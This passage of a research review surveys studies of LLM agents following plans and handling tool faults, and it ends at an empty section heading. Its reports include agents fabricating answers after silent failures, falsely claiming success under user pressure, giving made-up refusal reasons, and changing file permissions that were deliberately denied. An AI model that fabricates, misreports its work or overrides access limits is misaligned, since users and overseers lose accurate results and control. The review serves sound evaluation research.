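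Some of the extra calls weren't responses to surprises, because the software also goes back to the planner when a plan is invalid, for example when it refers to a step that doesn't exist. Still, all four models had the same questions, tools and database, so the large difference between them suggests that the rate of unplanned conditions depends on which model wrote the plan as well as on the environment.

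Even an exact count of replanning triggers would be an imperfect measure of how often execution meets something the plan left out. An empty result fires the trigger even when that result is correct, in which case the replanning prompt instructs the model to continue with its original plan. The count would also miss silent failures, which never fire the trigger.

The number of revision requests could also indicate how often execution meets something the plan left out. In Feng and colleagues' system, POrchestra, a subagent can pause at any point to send such a request. They don't report the number of requests per task, but they do report that communication between subagents and the orchestrator made up about 35% of the total cost on GAIA (partly an estimate) and 9% on Gaia2. These shares depend on the length of messages as well as their number, and may include the subagents' final reports,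 which use the same message format.

For training, Feng and colleagues kept 9,999 orchestrator decisions from 4,678 runs on one set of tasks (about 2.1 per run) and 4,539 decisions from 2,048 runs on Gaia2 scenarios (about 2.2 per run). A run without trouble needs two decisions, one to assign the task and one to finish. These averages would suggest that most runs had no revision, but the team had already filtered out an unstated number of decisions.

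One published Gaia2 run shows why revision requests and unplanned conditions don't match one to one. A subagent had to book a cab if a client confirmed a meeting within three minutes. It sent three revision requests. The first two were about irrelevant emails from other people, and only the third was about the client's reply. The subagent was instructed to report every new notification, so the number of requests depends partly on how much mail arrives.

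In one GAIA run, the task was to find the population of Greenland given in an old version of its Wikipedia page, but the subagent had no tool for reading old versions. Its second search returned a figure for the wrong year, yet the subagent took 26 actions before it asked for help. If it had used up its budget first, the problem would not have appeared in a count of help requests.

### Faults that researchers cause on purpose

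Many experiments cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to happen, a method called fault injection. Feng and colleagues removed a subagent's access to a tool at random points, and POrchestra recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. Otani and colleagues made their tools stricter, for instance by cutting a search from ten results to one, so that more calls would return nothing.

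Such experiments measure how a system responds to a fault. They can't show how often the fault occurs, because the researchers decide that. For a single kind of fault, the two quantities combine as

$$P(\text{run lost}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{no recovery} \mid \text{fault})$$

In the POrchestra test, the system lost 8% of the runs in which a tool became unavailable. That figure doesn't depend on how often tools become unavailable in real use. At the same rate, the system would lose 0.08% of all real runs this way if a tool became unavailable in 1% of them, and 4% if it happened in half.

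Gaia2 has a similar limitation, although its events look more natural. Its designers decided how many messages arrive during a scenario and when, so an agent's score depends on those choices. The score would carry over only to an office with a similar mix of interruptions.

### How small risks add up

Even a low rate per step matters in a long plan. Suppose that each step has a probability $p$ of meeting an unplanned condition and that the steps are independent. A plan of $n$ steps then gets through without one with probability

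$$(1-p)^n$$

If each step has a 5% chance of meeting something the plan left out, a ten-step plan avoids this in $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of runs, and a twenty-step plan in 36%. With a 1% chance per step, the figure is 90% for ten steps and 61% for fifty. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

"Intact" here means that nothing unplanned happened. Some unplanned conditions are harmless, so fewer plans break down than this calculation might suggest. If only one in five makes the plan unworkable, a 5% chance of an unplanned condition at each step becomes a 1% chance of a breakdown, and about 90% of ten-step plans can still reach the goal.

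In practice, a run that starts smoothly is often less likely to hit trouble at the next step, because some runs take place in much more reliable environments than others. The independence assumption ignores this. Suppose that half of all runs use websites that never cause trouble, and the other half use websites with a 10% chance of trouble per step. The average is still 5% per step, but now 67% of ten-step runs avoid trouble entirely. An expired login also concentrates problems in fewer runs, because it disrupts many steps of one run without affecting others.

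Differences in risk between the steps of a single plan instead lower the share of runs that stay intact. If one step has a 50% chance of trouble and the other nine have none, the average risk per step is still 5%, but only half of the runs stay intact. The risk may also rise as the plan gets older, because prices change and web pages move after the model writes the plan.

Early problems often cause later ones, as when an agent copies a wrong account number into every call that follows. This increases the number of problems in a run but doesn't change the share of intact runs, because a run stops being intact at its first problem.

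Otani and colleagues' results fit the general pattern, with accuracy falling for all four models as the longest chain of dependent steps grew. But questions with longer chains are also harder to plan correctly, so the decline can't be used to estimate $p$.

### The logs that would answer the question

Ordinary logging would capture most of the necessary data. For each run, the log would need to contain the model's original plan with a timestamp, and every tool call with its raw result. It would also need to include errors that the software repaired automatically, such as the wrong field names in the experiments by Otani and colleagues.

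The runs should be a random sample of real work, including runs that succeeded. For each step, an annotator would mark whether the plan covered the result and, if it didn't, whether the plan could still reach the goal. Comparing copies of the relevant pages or records saved at planning time and at the time of the step would help separate things that changed from things the planner never knew. To catch silent failures, someone would have to check a sample of the normal-looking results against an independent source.

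Software could do some of this work. Mittal and colleagues point to conformance checking, a method from business process research that compares a log with the procedure people were supposed to follow. It could find where a run departs from its plan, but it would miss cases where an agent follows a flawed plan.

Feng and colleagues already automate a judgment close to the one the annotators would make. Their model reads an assignment and everything that followed, then decides whether a later problem can be traced to the orchestrator's choices or to something else, such as a user changing the request. They use the answers for training and don't report how often the assignment was at fault. They instruct the model to answer no when in doubt, so a count based on its answers would probably be too low.

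If the true rate were 5% per step, about 1,800 steps would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That is 180 ten-step runs, or more if the problems cluster in certain runs. MAST's dataset is already much larger than that. Judging the steps would take longer than logging them, because annotators would have to do more than Zhang and colleagues did, and that work was slow even though it only required identifying one agent and one step per run.

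## Do executing agents keep to the plan they are given?

A gap in a plan can mislead an agent only if the agent follows the plan. In many systems nothing forces it to, because the plan is just text in the context and the agent still chooses every action. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four benchmarks and found that in ten of the twelve combinations, fewer than half of the runs carried out the plan's steps in order.

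### Three ways to run a task

In the first condition, agents ran an ordinary ReAct loop without a written plan. In the second, called Plan+ReAct, the model wrote a plan first and the same loop received it as text. In the third, software controlled the flow. It checked which kind of plan the model had chosen and passed the task to an executor built for that kind.

The model could choose from four kinds of plan. It can't change a *predefined* plan once execution starts, but it can revise a *sequential* plan after each step. A *hierarchical* plan splits the task into goals and subgoals. A *search* plan lists alternative approaches, which the executor tries separately before a judge picks the best run.

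The executor for predefined plans gives the agent one step at a time and never calls the planner again. But its prompt describes each step as a hint and instructs the agent to ignore the step if the task needs something else. The software therefore enforces only the order in which the agent receives the steps. On ALFWorld, agents with this executor completed 86% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, they completed about 30% of the steps and finished the whole plan in only 1% of tasks. Each run had a limit of 24 actions, which may explain part of the shortfall.

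Giving DeepSeek-V4 the plan as text only slightly improved its success on the ALFWorld tasks. It solved 44% with no plan, 48% with a plan in its context, and 56% with the executor for predefined plans.

### How often agents kept the plan

Oota and colleagues measured whether agents kept to the plan only for Plan+ReAct, because they count the third condition as faithful by construction. Their program drops any plan text that doesn't describe an action, then looks for an action that matches each remaining step. A run passes if every step has a match and the matches come in the planned order, even if there are extra actions in between or some actions fail.

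One plan for cleaning a mug had six steps: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. The agent had to try a second countertop before it could take a mug, but it did everything else as planned, so the run passed.

The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, overall and by the number of steps in the plan. Mind2Web is a set of multi-step tasks on websites.

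| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
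| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The paper's abstract summarizes this as 22–45% on three benchmarks, which leaves out WebArena and the lowest result, 12.1%. For WebArena, the paper's text gives a range of 65.6% to 69.1%, which doesn't match the table.

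Some of the decline with length follows from the all-or-nothing rule, since small risks at each step add up. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 36.7% of plans with 4 to 5 steps. If the risk per step were constant, it would keep to about 23% of plans with 6 to 7 steps, close to the 21.4% observed. The same calculation gives about 36% for Gemma-4, but the observed figure is 4.8%. Something besides length must contribute to Gemma-4's decline, possibly the type of plan. Its sequential plans for ALFWorld averaged 4.3 steps and it kept to 49% of them, while its hierarchical plans averaged 10 steps and it kept to under 1%.

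An agent can also fail the check without disobeying its plan, because it is allowed to change a sequential plan. In every repetition, DeepSeek-V4 labelled at least 107 of its 134 ALFWorld plans sequential. Predefined plans are a fairer test because the model has called them final. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 kept only 26% to 30% of these on Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified. On Mind2Web, they kept 51% to 57% of their sequential plans, about twice the rate for predefined ones. However, the sequential plans were slightly shorter, and the models may have chosen them for easier tasks. Oota and colleagues also don't print the instructions for the Plan+ReAct executor, so it isn't clear whether they told it that a predefined plan was binding.

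### How far to trust the check

Two people independently judged whether agents had kept to the plan in 100 ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, but given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on about 55 by chance, so their kappa was only 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other.

The program is therefore about as reliable as a person, though people often disagree on this task. (The MAST annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 after several rounds of revising their definitions.) They probably disagree partly because "keeping to the plan" has no precise meaning once an agent explores, retries and combines steps. The exact percentages in the table shouldn't carry much weight, and the validation covers only ALFWorld.

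Errors in the check could also exaggerate the effect of plan length. If the program failed to recognize 5% of the steps that an agent carried out, it would wrongly fail 23% of perfectly executed five-step plans and 40% of ten-step plans. Such errors could account for some of the gentler declines on Mind2Web and WebArena, but they aren't enough to explain a fall from 50% to 5%.

A single missed step also counts the same as dropping the plan altogether. Departures tend to cluster. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimated that each step off a task's usual solution path raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step is also off it, though it did not study supplied plans.

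### Plan compliance in coding agents

For coding agents, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) use a coarser measure that gives partial credit in *From Plan to Action*. They studied SWE-agent, a ReAct-style agent whose standard prompt contains a four-phase plan: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They ran four models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified under eight versions of the plan, or 16,000 runs before any repeats.

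Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Three scores go into the overall compliance score:

- coverage, $|\Phi \cap S| / |\Phi|$, the share of planned phases that occur at all;
- order, the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by $|\Phi|$;
- fidelity, $|\Phi| / |\Phi \cup S|$, which falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

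Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. An agent that only navigates, patches and submits skips half the plan, and scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its overall score is 0.63, so an agent can omit much of the plan and still get a middling score.

| Model | Issues fixed (%) | Coverage, fixed / not fixed | Overall compliance, fixed / not fixed |
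|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.90 |

Devstral-small, a small model specialized in coding, nearly always went through all four phases in order. It lost points only on fidelity, because it also ran the project's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider good practice. GPT-5 mini had identical scores for coverage and order, so it skipped phases but did the rest in sequence. It usually skipped the reproduction test.

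Compliance was higher in successful runs for three of the four models, and significantly higher for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The differences are small, and they could arise because hard issues lower both compliance and success. On 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that the models are less likely to have seen in training, compliance fell by 13% on average.

When the researchers deleted the plan, Devstral-small still mostly worked through the same four phases, while the two DeepSeek models often just navigated and patched. All four models fixed fewer issues. The plan had some influence, but a good part of the apparent compliance is what the models would have done anyway.

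Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, separate the two effects more cleanly. They gave agents tasks with two useful records to look up, in either order, and plans that put one or the other first. In a set of retail tasks, a GPT-5.6 model chose record A first in 84.9% of cases without a plan. A plan that put A first raised this only to 90.9%, but a plan that put B first lowered it to 0.3%. Across the six groups they tested, swapping the priority changed how often agents chose a given record first by 67 to 99 percentage points. Agents therefore do read plans and act on them, at least for the next lookup, which is all this experiment tested.

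### Three reasons for leaving a plan

An agent might depart from its plan because the plan no longer fits the situation, because the agent found a shortcut, or because it lost track. In the mug example, the mug might be in a cabinet instead of on the countertop. It might already be in the sink, making the trip to the countertop unnecessary. Or the agent might forget to clean it. All three cases can fail the same check, although only the last is clearly a mistake.

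Telling them apart requires checking, at the point of departure, whether the next planned step was still possible and, if so, still needed. Neither Oota and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues recorded this. A language model judge doesn't necessarily make this distinction either. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), whose scoring scheme Oota and colleagues adapted, instructs the judge to count every omitted step as a failure of adherence, whatever its effect on the result.

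Oota and colleagues had a model rate ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 and found almost no link between a plan's rating and success. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.18, so ratings explain at most about 3% of the variation in success. If agents failed mostly because their plans were bad, the link should be stronger.

This result can't show why an agent left its plan. The judge saw the goal, the tools and the plan, but not the house, so it could rate a plan highly even if the mug wasn't on the countertop where the plan had the agent look. The ratings also had little room to vary, with Plan+ReAct averages of 2.76 and 2.84 out of 3. The correlation is with success, but the relevant comparison is with whether the agent left the plan.

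The best evidence of shortcuts comes from GPT-5 mini. Liu and colleagues observe that it skips reproduction on easy issues, where the description often gives the bug's location, and follows the plan more closely on hard ones. This holds for the issues it fixed, where coverage rises from 0.72 on easy ones to 0.85 on hard ones. But among the issues it failed to fix, coverage falls from 0.82 to 0.62. Skipping steps may be good judgment on an easy bug, but on hard bugs it accompanied failure, and counting skipped phases doesn't distinguish between these cases.

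Losing track of the plan is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can remind the agent of it. When Liu and colleagues reinserted the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more issues, which suggests that some had been drifting. But measured compliance barely changed for three of the models, and the largest gain, for DeepSeek-V3, was about 0.02. For DeepSeek-R1, compliance fell from 0.76 to 0.71 in runs that fixed the issue and from 0.72 to 0.42 in runs that didn't.

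In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs of Llama-3.1-70B with and without the exchange in which it had written its plan, and compared the model's internal states on a scale where 0 means that they point in the same direction. The difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In 74% of 31 runs that followed the plan poorly, the difference dropped below 0.05 before the first visible departure from the plan. This hints at a link, but the difference shrank quickly in general, so the drop would often come before a departure even if the two were unrelated. In an exploratory test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

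In their other experiment, deleting old messages to save space cut success on ALFWorld from 56.7% to 22.0%, and keeping the plan while deleting the rest gave 20.7%. This suggests that forgetting the plan was not the main problem. The agents apparently needed the record of what they had seen and done more than they needed the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a cleaner test of this kind of lapse. Every turn, the model receives the next step of the plan and all the necessary facts, and it only has to keep a running total.

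A fourth reason agents depart from a plan is habit, which can affect them even when nothing unexpected happens and they haven't forgotten the plan. In one version of the plan, Liu and colleagues moved patching ahead of reproduction. Devstral-small covered 99% of the phases in its successful runs but scored 0.75 for order, exactly the score for doing the four phases in their usual sequence. It seems to have ignored the change almost every time. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found a similar pattern with the standing instructions that programmers leave for coding agents. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never. If they were forgetting at random, they would follow more of the instructions only some of the time, unless most instructions applied to only one or two tasks.

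This makes it risky to treat compliance as a goal in itself. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, presents LivePlan, a monitor that blocks actions such as submitting an untested patch and gives the agent advice. LivePlan raised the share of issues fixed by 9.9 percentage points on average. That gain may not come only from better compliance, because LivePlan also interrupts loops and gets much of its advice from a stronger model. On SWE-bench Pro, stock messages alone added 2 to 6 points, compared with 5 to 15 for the full system.

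The clearest examples of plans that stopped fitting are cases where the agent kept following them. Across the four models, Liu and colleagues found 31 cases in which a model consistently fixed an issue without the plan but consistently failed with it. Typically, the plan called for a test that reproduced the bug, and the model wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug.

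## What does an agent do when a step fails or returns a wrong result?

An agent can respond to a broken plan only if it notices that something is wrong. Researchers study both detection and response with fault injection, in which they make a tool fail or return bad data at a chosen point in a run and record what the agent does. The experiments below use single agents that choose each action after reading the last result. None of these agents reports to an orchestrator, so the results apply to subagents only by analogy. Not every fault breaks the plan, since a timeout, for instance, may clear on the second attempt.

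### Noticing

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which agents operate simulated services such as a file system or a trading account. Some trials had no fault. In the rest, Kraishan made one tool call fail either visibly or silently. In a visible failure, the call timed out, the tool disappeared, or a parameter had a new name. In a silent failure, the call returned a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

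Agents treated 91.3% of visible failures as problems, but only 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. These figures come from a language model judge that was given the call, its result and the agent's next output, but was not told whether there had been a fault. The judge's labels agreed with a person's at a kappa of 0.69.

These false alarms make the silent-failure figure look better than it is. If agents raise them equally often on faulted calls, the share of silent failures that they really caught is

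$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44$$

The same calculation gives 88% for visible failures. The rate varied only from 91.2% to 91.6% across kinds of visible failure, and Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result.

An agent could have caught some of the silent failures, such as a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity, but others may have been impossible to catch. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls reveal the truth after only some injected errors, so the agent's chance of catching the error can differ greatly between two runs with the same fault and the same outcome.

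Agents also miss errors that are plain from the data alone. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, present ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks on simulated tools. Its silent faults have to be recognizable by common sense, for example a negative price, or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. Nine models, with a prompt warning them that tools might fail, recovered from the following average percentages of the faults they met:

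| | Fault clears on retry | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Silent | 27.7 | 17.6 |

Recovery here means retrying successfully, finding another route, or stopping when there is none. It indirectly measures whether an agent notices a failure, since an agent that accepts a bad result has no reason to do any of these. Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 percentage points more success when nothing failed, but only 4.9 points more recovery. This trend is rough because it is based on only six models from several makers.

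*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar gap in five agent configurations. On average, the agents handled 9.2 out of 10 scenarios in which a tool failed or changed its format, but only 4.8 out of 10 in which it returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

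### What a fault costs

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated services in each faulted trial with their final state when the same model did the same task without a fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a fault's harm is measurable only if agreement falls clearly below that rate.

| Condition | Same end state (%) | Same tool 3+ times in a row (%) | Identical call 3+ times in a row (%) | Extra steps |
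|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3 | – | – | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 59.6 | 21.4 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 39.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2 | 17.6 | 1.8 | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 60.4 | 22.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The other rates are within the normal variation between runs. The measure may understate the effect of wrong values because it covers only what the agent changed, not what it told the user. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it, the account is still as it should be, so the measure doesn't detect the error.

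Agents often returned to the same tool after a fault, mostly with different arguments, and rarely got stuck repeating an identical call. Some tasks may need several calls to one tool even without a fault, and there are no repetition figures for fault-free trials, so the repetition figures of 12.5% to 22.2% can't all be attributed to the faults.

Agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault, meaning they treated the result as a problem (55.6% of trials), as when they didn't (55.7%). But this comparison combines different kinds of fault, and wrong values are both hard to notice and relatively harmless to the end state. Among trials with the same kind of fault, noticing was associated with 1.5 times the odds of recovery. The ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models.

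### Correct answers, fabrications and honest failures

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded what the agent reported. Its 30 multi-step tasks used real files, databases and a local web server, and each had a second route to the answer in case the first failed. Four models did the tasks under nine types of fault, with 2,100 faulted runs in total.

A model judge compared each final answer with the known correct one. An answer counted as a fabrication if the agent gave a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Fabrications can therefore include ordinary arithmetic slips, and honest failures include cases where the agent ran out of steps without answering.

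| Model | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| All four | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. When DeepSeek-V4 didn't reach the right answer, 83% of its runs ended in an honest failure, compared with 49% for Haiku. The two would score nearly the same on a benchmark that counted only correct answers, although users could rely on DeepSeek-V4 much more.

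The type of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Script ends with an error | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
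| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data may be too low. In about 100 of the 324 runs, the fault either never fired or had nothing to cut (for example, because the result was a single row). If none of those runs ended in a fabrication, the rate among the others would be about 56%.

When the system denied permission to read a file, agents almost never found the answer, partly because the researchers had blocked them from changing the file's permissions. When the researchers removed that block, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. In a real system, someone may have locked the file for a reason, in which case an agent that unlocks it oversteps its authority.

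Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. The type of fault explains only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%, so neither is much use for predicting a single run.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues trace most of the fabrication to what they call *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts bad data as valid when it first sees it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on that data. In one run, a truncated read returned only half of the rows in a table. The agent added up the revenue in those rows and reported 32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the true total was 48,750. It had correctly added numbers that came from a tool, but fabricated the claim that they covered every row.

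Another possible explanation is that agents retry until they run short of steps and then make something up. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by counting how often agents repeated the same visibly failing call when retrying could not fix the fault.

| Retries | Runs | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7 | 34.3 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9 | 69.0 | 19.0 |
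| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0 | 82.2 | 10.9 |

Agents that kept retrying mostly ended in honest failure, so fabrication doesn't seem to be a last resort after many attempts. But the table doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. Runs with partial data had the most fabrication, and they fall in the top row almost by definition because a call that returns truncated data never visibly fails. Agents that used up their steps on retries and never answered also count as honest failures. Among runs where the system denied access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

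Counting how often agents repeated the faulted call gives more direct evidence. In 554 of the 609 runs where the data came back partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed only what the tool returned, keeping the fault at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. They also reached the correct answer more often when told the data was unavailable (60.5%) than when given partial data (42.0%), presumably because they looked for another route. Fabrication fell from 25% of runs with partial data to none with an unavailability report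 in DeepSeek-V4, but much less in Llama-3.1-8B, from 37% to 33%.

### When the tool reports the failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool return something unusable every time, so the model had no way to answer correctly. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's result couldn't support or gave a made-up reason for refusing, such as a policy.

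With a prompt like those businesses use, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool returned an error status. When the status was "ok", the rate ranged from 3.5% for a tool response that was cut off early to 45.3% for a redacted value. The 45.3% includes answers that repeat the redaction mark as if it were the value. A person would probably notice this mistake, but a program might copy the mark into a database without detecting it.

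Kaynar and colleagues found that truncation was the most dangerous fault, while Sethi and colleagues found it the least dangerous of the silent faults. The results probably differ because Sethi and colleagues cut off the response before the requested value, leaving the agent nothing to report, whereas the agent in Kaynar and colleagues' tasks could still add up the remaining rows. Agents seem to fabricate most readily when the data they have yields a plausible answer.

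Agents can still fabricate answers after an explicit error message, as Kaynar and colleagues' agents did in 6% to 15% of such runs. Those agents had other files and tools from which to assemble a wrong answer, and the "fabrications" include ordinary mistakes.

Pressure from the user also affects whether an agent admits a failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request along with a tool call that had plainly failed, and had people label the 3,600 replies. Without special instructions, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that hadn't happened. Among the three larger models, neutral and urgent requests produced almost no such claims, but requests that insisted on a choice between given options produced them 85% of the time. Those requests were a fifth of the test, so they contributed 17 percentage points to the larger models' overall rate of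 28.5%. Each kind of pressure came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

### Retrying, correcting and stopping

After a dropped connection, the agent should usually retry the same call. If an argument is invalid, it should correct the call, and if a service refuses access, it should stop and tell the user. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether models choose correctly and whether the way the error reaches them affects their choice.

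In the first study, researchers left temporary errors in the tool's result, where agents normally find them. Five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When the researchers instead deleted the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models nearly always responded correctly to temporary errors and invalid arguments.

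Kraishan's agents also tended to change the arguments when they called a tool again. This makes sense when an argument was invalid, but it doesn't help when the service was only briefly unavailable.

Deleting the failed call caused a new problem in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. An explicit instruction not to call any tool again stopped it in 0 of 60 cases, but putting the instruction in a new user message after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60. Much larger Llama models behaved similarly. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, stopped in 95% of cases with the error in its usual place, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and the instruction added after it.

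Woo and colleagues then modified the software that runs the model to use the version that keeps the failed call. On ToolMaze tasks with visible errors, success rose by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, even though the software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors. The change made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Those tasks are scored on the final state after many steps, and one better decision may not change that state.

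They also ran a coding agent on six tasks in which a data service refused access. Without the added note, the agent made up a result file in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with another. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and made up nothing.

Software can also retry a failed call before the error reaches the model. When Mazumder and Lia added this to an agent running Llama-3.3-70B, it handled 10 of 10 timeouts instead of 3. Its score on stale data went from 4 to 3, since the software doesn't retry a call that appears to succeed. Automatic retries are also risky for tools that change something. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout doesn't prove the operation failed, so retrying a payment could send it twice.

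Agents without a warning in their prompt rarely stopped when they should have. Some ToolMaze tasks have only one route, so if a tool on that route disappears for good, the only correct response is to stop. No model stopped in more than 9% of such tasks.

### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan's results suggest that reasoning doesn't help agents recognize faults. Kraishan compared three pairs of models, each with a reasoning version, which deliberates before it replies, and an ordinary version from the same family. The reasoning versions treated a smaller share of faults as problems, by 9.3 percentage points. But Kaynar and colleagues found that removing their agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%.

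Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, whereas Kraishan compared ordinary models, which were already instructed to work step by step, with models that deliberate further. Both results could hold if a little reasoning between steps helps but additional deliberation doesn't.

The studies also measured different things. Kraishan's judge based its verdict on what the agent wrote after the fault, and a model that detects a problem while reasoning may act on it without mentioning it. The reasoning versions changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, which fits this explanation. But they recovered no more often, so they may just have been more inclined to try something else.

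Kaynar and colleagues' figures also suggest that written reasoning helped the agents recognize or admit that they didn't have an answer, but didn't help them find one. Removing the reasoning left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, at 45.5%, while honest failures fell from 37.1% to about 29% and additional fabrications replaced them. With partial data, removing it raised fabrication from 38% to 52%.

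*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that more reasoning is better. Training models to reason more, or switching on their thinking mode, made them more likely to hallucinate tool use when no suitable tool was available. DeepSeek-V4, the only reasoning model in Kaynar and colleagues' study, fabricated the least, but it differs from the other three models in many other ways. Kraishan's result also varies by pair. The difference was 16.6 points for Qwen but only 4.0 for DeepSeek, which was not statistically significant.

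The evidence supports letting an agent write out its reasoning between steps, but not choosing a reasoning model on the assumption that it will notice more errors.

### Does it help to ask for a check?

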